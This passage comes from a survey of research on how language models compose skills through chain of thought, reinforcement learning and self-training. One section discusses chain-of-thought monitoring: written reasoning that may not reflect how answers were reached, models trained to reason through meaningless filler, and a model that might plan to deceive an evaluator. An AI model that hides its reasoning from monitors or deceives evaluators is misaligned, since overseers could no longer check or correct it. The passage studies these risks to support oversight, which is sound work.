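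They tested their own formula on eight tasks, using about 200,000 prompts and three models from 2025 that write out their reasoning. The fitted values of r give a typical length for each task, 1/√r, at which the average squared error reaches the square of the threshold. By the formula, accuracy at that length is between 55% and 73%:

| Task | What c counts | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek R1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
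|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse a list | Items | 61 | 66 | 141 |
| Repeatedly multiply and add | Steps | 102 | 45 | 132 |
| Choose non-adjacent items with the largest sum | Items | 88 | 51 | 82 |
| Towers of Hanoi | Moves | 62 | 34 | 115 |
| Add, by any method | Digits | 16 | 16 | No fit |
| Add, by a given method | Digits | 24 | 32 | 21 |
| Add binary numbers | Digits | 11 | 15 | 14 |
| Multiply by 7,869 | Digits of the other number | 7 | 8 | 11 |

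The formula matched the measured accuracy well in most cases but failed completely for ordinary addition with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Raju and Netrapalli suspect that this model uses different methods for numbers of different lengths. When they told the model in the prompt to use one particular method, the formula matched again.

The prompts for several tasks included the algorithm, and accuracy still fell along the predicted curve, which counts against the idea that these models fail because they can't work out a procedure. Changing the prompt can reduce the errors. In one test, Gemini 2.5 Flash first converted each number into a polynomial, so that every digit carried a label for its place. The typical length for multiplication rose from 7 digits to 16, and Flash did better than Pro with the ordinary prompt. But the polynomial method also makes the model write more intermediate results, so less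 noise may not be the only reason for the improvement.

The evidence for the proposed mechanism is weaker than the evidence for the curve. Nobody measured the error vectors, and a formula with two adjustable numbers can fit many smoothly falling curves. The formula fit the data equally well when the width of the errors was assumed to grow with the square root of c, as it would if errors at different tokens were independent. Raju and Netrapalli preferred the other version because its values of q were easier to interpret. Even in that version, q for the multiply-and-add task was about 14 for Flash and 1 for Pro, though the possible wrong answers were the same for both models.

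The noise model and the expressivity theorems are compatible because the theorems limit what a model can do in a fixed number of passes, while the noise model describes how reliably a model carries out a procedure it can perform.

### What reviewers can read

The small-steps requirement limits the changes made to a system, and a forward pass changes only the text the system is working on. But a chain of thought gives reviewers intermediate states to check, like the partial answers in Ought's iteration scheme. If a model writes "cabc" on the way to "cbac", a person can check each half of the calculation separately.

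Developers also have a practical reason to keep models writing out their intermediate steps. Raju and Netrapalli suggest that models are nearly perfect on short tasks because choosing a definite token at each step discards small errors. A calculation that stays inside the network would not get this correction.

A network with a fixed number of layers per token can still do complex computation without writing it out. Bai and colleagues' network has only two layers and multiplies four-digit numbers without writing any intermediate steps. Looped networks, which helped with two-hop questions, pass an intermediate result back to the lower layers without turning it into a word.

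Even when a model writes out its reasoning, the text may not show how it reached the answer. Balesni and colleagues cite several studies in which the written reasoning did not reliably reflect what caused the answer. They also describe an experiment that trained models to use meaningless filler, such as rows of dots, in place of written steps. The models could solve reasoning tasks this way, though learning to do so was hard and required a particular mixture of training data.

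The failures on two-hop questions are also only limited reassurance, because a model planning to exploit a flaw in its training or deceive an evaluator might find most of the relevant facts in its prompt. Internal composition works better on those facts than on facts learned separately in training. Balesni and colleagues therefore recommend testing directly whether a monitor that reads the chain of thought can catch an agent attempting a harmful task.

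Deng's training method shows how a series of small changes can remove the written steps that reviewers rely on. Each stage deletes only eight tokens, and the network would still multiply correctly in a test of final answers. To notice the change, reviewers would have to test the system after every transform, both with and without written steps, and compare the results.

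## Whether reinforcement learning builds new skills from old ones

Deng's method trains a model to reproduce examples. Reinforcement learning (RL) instead rewards a model's own successful attempts, and researchers disagree about what this adds. In one view described by Setlur and Kumar, RL "sharpens" a model, making it more likely to give correct answers it could already produce. In the other, RL discovers strategies that the original model never produces.

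The answer matters for the small-steps requirement because it affects how well reviewers could preview a round of training by sampling the existing model many times. If RL only makes existing skills more reliable, anything the model could do after training would already appear occasionally in those samples, but if RL can combine those skills into new ones, the samples would miss some of them.

### The case for sharpening

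*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared language models before and after RL on mathematics, programming and picture-based problems. The models trained with RL did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models caught up and then overtook them on every benchmark when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a model with 32 billion weights solved about nine percentage points more of the problems before RL than after it, given 128 attempts at each.

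Suppose a model solves problem A in 5% of attempts and problem B in 1%. After RL, it solves A in 60% of attempts but never solves B. Its average success rate rises from 3% to 30%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the original model would solve both about 92% of the time, while the RL-trained model could solve only A.

More attempts also mean more lucky guesses, so Yue and colleagues checked by hand some of the written reasoning for the hardest questions the models had solved in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The original model had at least one sound solution for 24 of its 25 questions, and the RL version for 23 of 25. Guessing is a smaller worry in programming, where an answer has to pass a set of tests.

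Yue and colleagues also found that the original models already gave reasonable probability to the solutions that the RL models wrote. By contrast, distillation, which trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, often extended the range of problems a model could solve.

A simple calculation shows why RL depends on what a model already does. Suppose a particular step, such as applying f to the output of g, appears in a share p of the model's attempts. Attempts with the step succeed with probability r₁ and attempts without it succeed with probability r₀. It follows from a result in *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* that the step's share among successful attempts exceeds p by

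p(1 − p)(r₁ − r₀)/R,

where R is the overall success rate. If p is 2%, r₁ is 50% and r₀ is 10%, the step appears in about 9% of successes, so rewarding those successes makes it more common. If p is zero, RL has nothing to reinforce.

A language model gives almost every sequence of tokens some probability, so few solutions are strictly impossible for it. Yue and colleagues point out that even sampling tokens at random would eventually produce a correct solution. Yuan and colleagues stop at about 1,000 attempts for the same reason. Both groups therefore ask what a model can do in a practical number of attempts, so experiments can settle their dispute.

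By that standard, RL creates a new ability if it raises a solution's probability from one in a million to one in ten. In Solomonoff's terms, the conceptual jump size falls by a factor of 100,000. But a one-in-a-million success would almost never occur in training, so RL would have to build up to it through easier problems.

### From two string functions to five

Yuan and colleagues tested this with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a language model with eight billion weights, and 25 string functions with meaningless names such as func_16. They showed the model each function's definition while it produced training solutions, then removed the definitions and fine-tuned it on the correct solutions, so it had to remember what each function does.

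In a second stage, they divided the functions into two groups, trained the model on problems from one group, and tested it on the other. The model had practised every function in the test chains, but only one at a time.

They compared RL with rejection fine-tuning, using the same two-function problems for both. Rejection fine-tuning samples the model's own attempts, keeps those with correct answers and trains the model to reproduce them token by token.

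| Second stage of training | Accuracy on two-function chains | Accuracy on three-function chains |
|---|---|---|
| RL on single functions | Below 25% | Near zero |
| RL on two-function chains | 64% | 27% |
| Rejection fine-tuning on two-function chains | 15% | At most 2.6% |

RL on single functions raised accuracy on them to about 90%, but the improvement barely carried over to chains of functions. When RL included two-function chains, accuracy on four-function chains rose from 1% to 15%, with smaller gains on five-function chains.

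RL also changed the kinds of mistakes the model made. Yuan and colleagues had another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, classify the answers to three-function problems. Before RL, more than half of the answers ignored the composition, for example by working out only one function, and more than a third misread its structure. After RL on two-function chains, the model never ignored the composition, and its main mistake was getting individual functions wrong.

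It was still far from perfect. A model that applied each function correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors, and never made a mistake in combining them would get 73% of three-function chains right. Some of the shortfall may come from longer strings. For example, func_15 puts a mark on each side of every letter, so the next function gets a string three times as long.

The pass@k results suggest why Yue and colleagues saw only sharpening. On chains of one or two functions, which the original model could often solve given many attempts, RL's advantage shrank as the number of attempts grew. On chains of five, it grew from about 4 percentage points with one attempt to about 25 with 1,024. Yuan and colleagues argue that Yue's benchmarks contained too many problems the original models could already solve, so there was little reason for RL to teach them anything new.

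The contrast with rejection fine-tuning is harder to interpret, because next-token prediction can teach composition. Ramesh's networks learned that way and handled thousands of new chains. The comparison shows only that one model learned much less from fine-tuning on its own correct answers than from RL on the same problems.

A model can also succeed on longer chains either by learning to combine skills or by learning to keep going for longer. Park, Kaur and Arora warn in *How does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* that researchers often confuse the two. The 64% result on two-function chains avoids this problem because those chains were no longer than the training chains, and their functions came from the other group.

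### Transfer to arithmetic

Yuan and colleagues also tested the models on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers into an expression that equals a target. For example, a player given 3, 5 and 7 and a target of 22 could answer 3 × 5 + 7. None of the models had been trained with RL on Countdown, but some had learned its basic skills through rejection fine-tuning.

| Training | Accuracy with three numbers |
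|---|---|
| Basic skills of both tasks | About 17% |
| The same, then RL on single string functions | About 20% |
| The same, then RL on single string functions and two-function chains | 35% |
| Basic string skills only, then RL on single string functions and two-function chains | Complete failure |

On puzzles with four numbers, the third model still solved about 6%, while the others solved almost none. The last model's failure shows that practice at combining string functions did not make up for lacking the basic skills of Countdown.

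A safety reviewer could easily overlook this transfer. If a developer described the RL stage as training on string puzzles, the reviewer might test only string puzzles and not learn that accuracy on an arithmetic task had doubled.

### Steps that merge into larger steps

Llama had been trained on a vast amount of text before these experiments, and much of it must have contained multi-step reasoning, so RL might have strengthened a general tendency to compose skills instead of creating one. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) removed this uncertainty by training a 12-layer transformer from scratch on a task where they knew all the data and could check every step.

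The task uses an alphabet of 20 letters and a list of rules for replacing one letter with a longer string. The model expands a letter by applying a rule forwards and contracts a string by applying one backwards. For example, the rule b → dff lets it contract "dff" to "b". The model was pre-trained on random sequences of single expansions and contractions. During RL, it then received long strings and earned a reward for contracting each one to the right letter.

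The model had a limit of 256 tokens for each answer. At difficulty 1, a solution by single contractions fits within the limit. At each higher difficulty, the solution needs one more step than the level before, so the model can finish only if it finds a shortcut. Abdulsalam and colleagues sorted everything the model wrote into four kinds of step:

- **Primitive:** one contraction from the list of rules.
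- **Macro:** several contractions in sequence, written as one. If "ae" contracts to "c" and "bc" contracts to "a", the model can go from "bae" straight to "a".
- **Parallel:** separate contractions made at the same time, such as "dffae" to "bc".
- **Spurious:** a change that the rules do not allow.

The reward depended only on the format and the final letter, so an answer with a spurious step could still earn full reward. The reward did not directly favour valid shortcuts.

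Here is how many problems the model could solve before RL, with 1,024 attempts at each of 16 problems per level:

| Difficulty | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10 |
| 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 |

After RL training on only the first three levels, the model solved problems at the two hardest levels within 16 attempts. Sampling the original model 1,024 times would not have shown that RL would lead to this result.

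The improvement came in phases. At first, the model only got better at primitive contractions. Macros began to increase after about 5,000 rounds of training and outnumbered primitive contractions by about round 12,500. Parallel contractions spread later. The model kept finding new macros, fastest at around round 10,000, but by the end it had already used most of the macros it wrote at earlier checkpoints. It had built up something like Schmidhuber's library of stored programs, except that the library was in its weights.

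### Why RL did better than copying successes

Rejection fine-tuning improved faster than RL at the start of this experiment, then levelled off. It produced plenty of steps outside the list of rules, so a lack of exploration did not cause the plateau, but most of those steps were spurious.

Abdulsalam and colleagues explain the difference through the RL method they used, called GRPO, which is also the method in Yuan's experiments. GRPO samples a group of answers to the same problem and scores each one relative to the group's average. Suppose n of the G answers succeed, and a certain kind of step appears in k⁺ of the successes and k⁻ of the failures. Leaving aside some details of the algorithm, GRPO makes the step more likely if

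k⁺/n − k⁻/(G − n)

is positive, and less likely if it is negative.

Suppose two of the four answers in a group succeed. A spurious step that appears in one success and both failures scores 1/2 − 2/2 = −1/2, so GRPO makes it less likely. A valid macro that appears in both successes and neither failure scores +1, so GRPO makes it more likely. Rejection fine-tuning discards the failures and trains the model to copy the spurious step, because it appears in half of the remaining answers.

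GRPO gets no training signal from a problem if every answer in a group fails or every answer succeeds. The mix of difficulties therefore matters, because the easy problems in the training data gave the model a reward long before it could solve the hard ones.

Abdulsalam and colleagues also show that the two methods would initially push the model in the same direction if they had unlimited samples and made very small updates. The advantage of RL comes from learning over many rounds with only a few answers per problem. This advantage may therefore vary with the number of answers and the training details. Their experiment used groups of only four answers.

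### What the earlier training had to supply

The pre-training data contained no macros, but its structure still determined whether RL could create them. Abdulsalam and colleagues varied how often contractions followed one another in the data. When long runs of contractions were rare, the model never reliably developed macros or parallel contractions.

A control dataset had about as many contractions as a more successful dataset, but fewer of them came one after another. The model trained on it did about as badly as the one trained on data with no extra contractions. For RL to succeed, the model had to have already seen the operation used several times in a row, not just practiced it individually.

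This weakens the strongest version of the discovery view. The macros were new, but the data already included step-by-step string reduction, so RL shortened a procedure whose parts the model could already follow.

### The same test on a language model

The strings in this task are arbitrary, so a macro such as "bae" to "a" could be a memorised fact instead of a general operation. To find out, Abdulsalam and colleagues had Qwen3-4B, a language model with four billion weights, simplify Boolean circuits. These combine true-or-false inputs using operations such as ∧ ("and"), ∨ ("or") and ⊕, which gives "true" when exactly one of its two inputs is true.

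Since Y ⊕ Y is always false, X ⊕ (Y ⊕ Y) simplifies to X. The model first learned to do this in two steps, removing one operation at a time. The researchers replaced the names of the operations with meaningless tokens so the model could not recall the rules of logic from pre-training. They then used RL to train the model on problems with a limit of 128 tokens, and some circuits could be simplified within that limit only by using shortcuts.

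Before RL, the model solved 39 of 40 circuits that fitted within the limit, but it rarely solved the others even in 1,024 attempts. After RL, with 16 attempts, it solved 27 of the 40 circuits that required saving one step, 20 that required saving two, six that required saving three and four that required saving four. Each of these solutions used at least one valid macro, and an exact check found no invalid steps.

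| Shortcut | Did RL problems require it? | Correct uses on new circuits |
|---|---|---|
| X ⊕ (Y ⊕ Y) → X | Yes | 20 of 20 |
| X ∧ (Y ⊕ ¬Y) → X | Yes | 22 of 22 |
| X ∨ (Y ⊕ Y) → X | No | 7 of 9 |
| (X ∧ Y) ∨ X → X | No | 0 of 11 |

The symbol ¬ means "not". The first three shortcuts all remove a part that is always true or always false. The model never found the fourth, which works for a different reason. So the model had learned more than a list of strings, but what it learned carried over only to problems closely related to those it trained on.

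Meaningless names make it harder for Qwen to use what it learned about logic in pre-training, but they may not prevent it entirely. Once the model has learned how an operation behaves, it could match it to one from pre-training. The experiment with letters doesn't have this problem, and the two experiments together are more convincing than either alone.

Like Deng's method, the training removed written steps that a reviewer could have checked, such as the line in which B ⊕ B becomes false. An exact checker can still test the larger step, but nobody has one for ordinary written reasoning. In these experiments, limiting length and rewarding the final answer was enough to make the model write fewer, larger steps.

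### Training on parts and training on wholes

He and colleagues tested whether RL on single operations helps a model with sequences of operations, and vice versa. They trained one copy of a model on each kind of problem for the same number of training steps, then tested both copies on both kinds. Their main model was Qwen3-4B-Instruct.

One example starts with the list [1, 2, 3]. A single operation might insert 4 at position 2, counting from zero, which gives [1, 2, 4, 3]. A sequence might continue by deleting the number at position 0, which leaves [2, 4, 3], and then inserting 5 at position 1, which gives [2, 5, 4, 3]. The model earns a reward only if the final list is right.

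The researchers trained on problems of length 5 to 10 and tested up to length 30, using three kinds of dependency graph:

| Dependency graph | Added difficulty | RL on single operations | RL on whole tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chain that repeats one skill | Staying correct for many steps | Slight gains on whole tasks | Gains on both kinds of task |
| A chain that mixes skills | Switching between insertion and deletion | Little or no gain on whole tasks | Clear gains on whole tasks |
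| Branches that merge | Finding and combining earlier results | Falls quickly to near zero on whole tasks | Much better, but falls sharply with length |

On the branching tasks, every version of the model was almost perfect at the single operations, so poor performance on those operations could not explain the failure. The model also did about as well on single operations after training on whole tasks as after training on the operations directly. The results for mixed chains were similar with two other language models, which had seven and eight billion weights.

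The comparison favours whole tasks in one respect, because each sequence contains 5 to 10 operations, so the model practised more operations per problem. This could help explain why training on whole tasks did so well on the parts. It doesn't explain the branching result, where scores were already near their maximum and extra practice at the parts could hardly have improved them.

He and colleagues also tried supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions that a program had generated. The fine-tuned model did well on lengths like those in training but much worse on longer ones. Performance dropped less with RL.

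### Compounding errors and missing situations

He and colleagues give a theoretical account of this asymmetry. Let ε be the model's error rate on the single operations in its training data. For a task with T operations, they prove that

probability of failure ≤ C × ε,

where C measures how well the training data covers the situations that arise during the task. To find C, take each situation, divide the average number of times it comes up in a task that has gone correctly so far by its share of the training data, and keep the largest result.

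C is at least T whenever the model has some chance of completing the whole task. If training uses the same mix of single operations as whole tasks do, C equals T. In that case, with 20 operations and an error rate of 1% each, the bound is 20%, close to the 18% that independent errors would give.

Poor coverage can be far worse. Suppose a model handles every situation correctly except one, which makes up 0.1% of the training data but comes up once in every whole task. The model's error rate on single operations is only 0.1%, but it fails every whole task. Here C is at least 1,000, so the bound gives no useful guarantee.

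Mixed chains can produce such situations because a deletion may leave a list or tree in a state that rarely appears when training starts each operation afresh. Branching tasks also require the model to choose among operations when several are ready at once. Single-operation problems offer no such choice, so even perfect accuracy on them doesn't show how the model will choose.

Transfer in the other direction, from whole tasks to single operations, is easier because a whole task starts with a single operation. If a mistake in that first operation always makes the final answer wrong, a model that fails 10% of whole tasks gets at most 10% of first operations wrong. This limit applies only to situations that occur at the start of a task, but it stays the same however long the task is.

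The bound is only an upper limit on failure, so a model with poor coverage may still do well if it happens to generalise. High scores on atomic skills are therefore weak evidence of whether a model will succeed or fail at composite tasks.

### Unfamiliar skills and tool calls

Training on whole tasks helped much less when a test needed a skill the model had not practised. He and colleagues found only modest improvement on data structures that require calculations in several dimensions, and on stories about clinic appointments and travel between galaxies that the model first had to translate into familiar problems. This agrees with Yuan's Countdown result, where practising composition helped only a model that already had the basic skills.

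They also ran a small test on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark in which a model turns a user's request into calls to software tools. Training on requests that needed one call did not carry over well to requests that needed several, while training on requests that needed several worked well for both.

In this test, the model has to notice that a request has several parts and write a correct call for each. These parallel calls do not depend on one another's results, so they are not composite tasks. The result suggests that the asymmetry extends beyond data structures, but the test does not measure whether a model can carry an intermediate result from one tool to the next.

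### Which skills must come first

If RL has to work on combinations, a developer still has to decide what to teach first. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (Cheng, Yin and colleagues, 2025) studies questions that combine facts stored in a model's weights with facts in its prompt. For example, the prompt might name a newspaper's new chief editor, and the model would have to recall the editor's business partner and that partner's occupation.

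They invented the people and facts, then fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-1.5B, a model with 1.5 billion weights, in two ways. One version trained on questions that used only stored facts and questions that used only facts in the prompt. The other trained directly on questions that needed both. Before any RL, their accuracy on the combined questions was:

| Training questions | Familiar sequences of relations | New sequences of familiar relations | Sequences with an unfamiliar relation |
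|---|---|---|---|
| The two skills separately | 35% | 28% | 24% |
| Both skills together | 90% | 76% | 18% |

A relation here is a link such as "business partner" or "occupation". A relation is unfamiliar if it never appeared in a training question. Direct training did far better on familiar relations and slightly worse on unfamiliar ones.

RL on the combined questions greatly improved the version that had learned the skills separately, while the version trained on combined questions gained almost nothing. To rule out the amount of data as the cause, Cheng and colleagues varied the share of about 181,000 combined questions that they set aside for RL, from 90% down to 10%. The version with separate skills did clearly better on unfamiliar relations at every share. A model that had learned only one of the two skills did not generalise well after RL.

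The "atomic" questions in this study each involved two to five facts in sequence. A model that learned to answer them had already practised chaining stored facts together, or chaining facts from the prompt. RL added the mixing of the two sources. Under Yuan's definition, much of the training on atomic questions would count as composite, so the study is a less clear case for teaching the parts first than it appears.

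*From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* recommends nearly the opposite. It uses Yuan's string functions and finds that supervised fine-tuning on chains of two or three functions prepares a model for RL better than fine-tuning on single functions. This held even when the test was a single function.

### How much composition, and at which stage

The same work isolates the effect of the problems used in RL by starting both runs from the same model, fine-tuned on chains of three functions. On new chains of four, the model's accuracy was 4.8% before RL, 14.8% after 300 steps of RL on single functions, and 42.6% after 300 steps on chains of three.

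In another experiment, the researchers removed eight of the 24 functions from the RL data, then tested two ways of putting them back. Training on the missing functions alone did little for longer chains that used them, while training on chains that included them recovered most of the loss. Leaving four functions out of the earlier fine-tuning also lowered accuracy, even when the RL data used all the functions. After RL, that model scored 36% on new chains of three, compared with 55% for a model that had the same functions in its RL data but whose fine-tuning had covered them all.

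Models also generalised best when RL used combinations that were absent from fine-tuning, and worst when fine-tuning had already covered every combination in the RL data. This may explain part of Cheng's result, since models that had already trained on combined questions had little left to learn from more of them in RL.

The two studies conflict less than their recommendations suggest. Both find that a model needs every basic skill before RL and that RL should require something the earlier training did not. They differ on whether the first stage should teach skills separately or in combination, and they use "separately" in different senses.

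*Select and Improve* is harder to reconcile with Yuan's work, because its RL taught composition only when fine-tuning had included some. One possible reason is the difficulty of the RL problems. Those in *Select and Improve* had three to five parts, each of which could take one or two calculations. Yuan's problems had two functions, and the model could already solve many of them given enough attempts. A model that almost never solves a three-part problem gets almost no reward, so it may need two-part examples before RL just to start earning reward. Nobody has tested this explanation by giving both models the same range of difficulties.

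Yuan and colleagues attribute the negative results in *OMEGA* to its training, which used RL only on separate skills and so never rewarded the model for combining them. *OMEGA* does suggest, though, that RL can help a model combine skills that are closely related and that it has practised enough together.

None of these studies establishes a minimum amount of composite data. Cheng's version with separate skills still improved greatly with RL on about 18,000 composite questions, the smallest number tested. In the string experiments, the variety and difficulty of the combinations seem to matter at least as much as their number.

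### Where the five studies agree

Experiments by Yuan, Abdulsalam, He and Cheng, and those in *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, all found that RL on problems that require combining skills can help a model solve problems unlike those in its training. In each case, some form of supervised training on composite problems generalised less well. When researchers trained models only on the individual skills, the training transferred poorly to problems that combined them.

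The results are compatible with most of what Yue and colleagues measured, because RL can both make a model more reliable on problems it can already sometimes solve and build longer procedures when the training problems reward them. But the results count against the broader claim that sampling the original model shows the limit of what RL can achieve. On problems where the original model almost always failed, the trained model succeeded within 16 attempts in one study, and in another its advantage grew over 1,024 attempts.

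All five papers used tasks with clear parts and answers that a program could check. In a research project or a business negotiation, nobody can list the atomic skills, and a reward for the final result may come late or be wrong. Even in Abdulsalam's task, which had 20 letters and a known set of rules, a faulty reward allowed spurious steps.

The language models named in these experiments had between 1.5 and eight billion weights, probably far fewer than the leading systems have. A larger model might need less practice at combining skills because it already got that practice in pre-training, in which case RL would look more like sharpening. It might also have many more skills to combine, so a short period of RL could unlock more tasks at once. We can't tell from these experiments whether either happens, because none repeats the same controlled training across a wide range of model sizes.

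## Repeated self-training and growing skill libraries

The RL experiments in the previous section trained a model on problems researchers had prepared. Other systems use what they learned in one round to produce the training material for the next, as AlphaGo Zero did when it trained on the results of its own searches. Each round is one transform, and the chain can continue as long as the system's output is good enough to learn from.

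The system can store new skills in a network's weights by training the network on new examples, or it can add programs or written instructions to a library and use them in later solutions.

### Training on answers to slightly harder problems

A network that has learned to add numbers of up to ten digits may also get many eleven-digit sums right. *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2025) uses this as the basis for a training method. The researchers first train a transformer with 14 million weights on problems with correct answers, up to a certain difficulty. The network then answers slightly harder problems, and the researchers add those answers to its training data and train it further. Each later round repeats this with harder problems, and the researchers supply no correct answers after the first stage.

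Here is how far the networks got with high accuracy:

| Task | Problems with correct answers | Filter | Reached by self-training | Without the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add, writing the last digit first | 1–16 digits | None | 100 digits | – |
| Copy or reverse a string | 1–10 symbols | None | Over 120 symbols | – |
| Add, writing the first digit first | 1–10 digits | Length | 70 digits | Collapse within ten rounds |
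| Multiply, with written steps | Up to 5 × 5 digits | Length and agreement | 9 × 9 digits | 13.7% correct at 6 × 6 digits |
| Find the path through a maze | Up to 9 moves | Agreement | 30 moves | Collapse |

Addition is easier when the last digit comes first because each new digit depends on only two digits and a carry. In the usual order, the first digit can depend on a carry from the far end of the number.

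The length filter discards answers that are much shorter than the longest one in the same batch, because networks tend to leave out digits or whole steps on longer problems. The agreement filter compares answers from several networks with different random starts, and keeps an answer only if all or nearly all of them give it. When multiplying five-digit numbers by six-digit numbers, five networks were right 31% of the time on average. When at least four of them agreed, their answer was right 93.3% of the time. There are many ways to get a long multiplication wrong, so networks rarely make the same mistake by chance.

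Going straight from multiplying 5-digit numbers to multiplying 6-digit numbers worked badly, so the researchers lengthened one of the two numbers by one digit at a time. Self-training also needs some initial success. Networks that multiplied without writing out the steps performed too poorly on longer numbers for self-training to start.

### Assembling the answer from parts

In *Compositional Self-Improvement*, someone supplies a way to divide a harder problem, the model answers the parts, and a rule joins the answers, so the model does not have to guess the answer to the whole problem. One task asks for commands in Bash, a language for controlling a computer. Asked to output the first five lines of a text and then sort them in descending order, the model writes "head -5" for the first step and "sort -r" for the second. The rule joins them into "head -5 | sort -r". The model then trains to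 produce the whole line directly from the request. The 2018 amplification experiments worked in a similar way.

The researchers compared this with training on the model's own direct answers to the same problems. They also tested the initial model with the problems already divided into parts, which takes no further training:

| Task | Initial training | Test | Initial model | Trained on direct answers | Trained on assembled answers | Initial model, given the parts |
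|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a route through connected rooms | 1 room | 2–13 rooms | 0% | 0% | 80.9% | 88.6% |
| Add | 3–7 digits | 8–23 digits | 0% | 0% | 93.7% | 23.2% |
| Find the longest run of one symbol | 6–10 symbols | 11–83 symbols | 59.8% | 75.9% | 97.6% | 87.9% |
| Write a chain of Bash commands | 1 command | 2–6 commands | 5.2% | At most 11% | 88.1% | 94.9% |

For rooms and Bash commands, the initial model did better when given the parts of each problem than the trained model did without them. Training on these tasks mostly taught the model to do in one go what it could already do piece by piece. That is still useful when nobody is available to divide each new problem. After training on chains of at most four commands, the model also got 82.6% of six-command chains right.

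In the other two tasks, the joining rule is sometimes wrong. To add 1160 and 2245 in blocks of two digits, the model works out 11 + 22 = 33 and 60 + 45 = 105. The rule joins these into 33105, but the answer is 3405. The researchers therefore discarded every training problem in which a carry crosses from one block to the next. Without this filter, accuracy on 8 to 23 digits was only 33.5%. The model trained with the filter could still solve sums with such carries, perhaps because it had practised carrying inside the blocks.

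Filtering did not work as well for runs of symbols. The longest runs in the strings 01111 and 11200 are four and two symbols, but joined together the strings contain six 1s in a row. Discarding such cases removes the wrong answers but also leaves the model with no examples of runs longer than those in the parts. When a run across the join was three symbols longer than the longest run in either part, accuracy was close to zero. The overall score was still 97.6% because such runs are rare. Coverage also mattered for Bash, where thirty commands appeared in training only on their own. Accuracy fell from 88% on chains without these commands to 46% on chains made entirely of them.

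A third cause of failure was unreliable parts. A model that started with 99.4% accuracy on single rooms reached the 80.9% in the table, but one that started with 79.9% reached only 19.4%. The researchers prove a simple bound that covers both bad parts and bad rules:

share of wrong training answers ≤ ε + ξ,

where ε is the chance that at least one part is wrong and ξ is the chance that the rule would fail even with correct parts. As with failed checks along a chain of steps, ε depends on how the errors overlap. With ten parts that are each wrong 10% of the time, it can be anywhere from 10% to 100%. Assembled answers are sure to be better than direct ones if ε + ξ is below the model's error rate on the whole problem. In the first round of the Bash experiment, 91% of the assembled answers were right, compared with 8% of the direct ones.

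The gains were smaller on questions about real people and events. A model with nine billion weights improved from 38% to 52% on questions that require four facts when it used text passages containing those facts. Only 65% of its assembled answers were right in the first round, and most of the mistakes came at the final step.

The researchers also tried Lee's length filter on addition. Their networks had learned to add numbers of up to seven digits and could manage eight. Self-training on direct answers took them to nine digits in the first round and no further in the next 15, because the filter can't catch a wrong sum of the right length. Lee and colleagues had started with longer numbers, and their networks may have generalised further beyond their training lengths in each round. Self-training on direct answers therefore depends on how far a network generalises beyond the lengths it was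 trained on, which is hard to know in advance.

### One assembled round before RL

*Compositional Self-Improvement* used a single round of assembled answers to prepare a model for RL in its string experiment. The researchers first trained a six-layer transformer on 200,000 chains of one function and 200,000 chains of two, which covered every ordered pair of functions. The model wrote the result of each function before giving its final answer. The researchers then had it assemble answers to 512 chains of five functions by applying one function at a time, and briefly fine-tuned it on these answers, 77% of which were correct.

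| Stage | Accuracy on chains of four | Accuracy on chains of five |
|---|---|---|
| Initial model | 0.2% | 0% |
| After one assembled round | 38.7% | 11.5% |
| After that round and RL | 50.1% | 19.2% |
| RL without the assembled round | Below 3% | 0% |

RL alone never produced a correct answer on chains of five, so it never earned a reward, even with twice the budget of generated text. After the assembled round, the model produced some correct answers that RL could reinforce, even though almost a quarter of the training answers were wrong. On Python programs made of three functions, where the initial model sometimes succeeded, the assembled round only reduced the amount of generated text needed. RL reached 55.6% with it, and 54.3% without it on twice the budget.

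### A solver that invents its next task

In all of these experiments, people chose the harder problems. OOPS, Schmidhuber's program search, also needed someone to supply tasks in a helpful order. In *POWERPLAY* (2011), Schmidhuber proposed letting the system invent its own tasks.

PowerPlay searches for a task and a change to its problem solver at the same time. It accepts a pair only if the old solver fails the new task and the new solver passes both it and every earlier task. The search gives more time to candidates that take fewer bits to describe, as OOPS does, and stops at the first pair it accepts. The "simplest" unsolved task is therefore the one that takes the least time to invent, solve and check. A task can also be to solve an old problem faster or with less code.

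At first, PowerPlay may accept a trivial task, such as copying the input. Once the solver can copy any input, further copying tasks no longer count as new, so the search must find a different kind of task. Inventing tasks may speed up progress because the system can usually find an easy next step, whereas a task from a teacher might be far too hard for it.

Repeating every old test would become slow as the list grows. PowerPlay can record which parts of the solver each task uses and repeat only the tests that a change could affect. Changes that affect few old skills are quicker to check, so the search tends to find them first and the solver tends to develop separate modules.

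Schmidhuber acknowledges that this search is greedy. A long series of easy tasks may delay a hard one that matters more, and the skills may not help with problems people care about. He suggests that users insert their own tasks to steer the system. *POWERPLAY* describes a general design whose solver can be a program or a neural network.

### A library built from shared code

DreamCoder starts with tasks that people supply and builds a library of program parts for solving them. Ellis, Wong and colleagues (2020), in *DreamCoder*, describe a cycle with three stages:

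1. **Solve.** The system searches for programs that produce the right outputs on each task's examples. A neural network looks at the examples and suggests which instructions to try first.
2. **Extract.** The system looks for code that its solutions share and adds it to the library.
3. **Practise.** The system combines library parts at random to make new problems, solves them, and trains the network on these solutions and on those from the first stage.

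Shared code is often hard to see. One program might double every number in a list and another subtract one from every number, with few instructions in common. DreamCoder considers many equivalent ways of writing each program, about 10¹⁴ in this example, using a compact representation that avoids listing them one by one. It finds that both can use a routine that applies any given operation to every item. It keeps a new routine if this reduces

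length of the library + total length of the solutions written with it,

where both lengths are in bits. A routine that helps with only one task will usually cost more than it saves.

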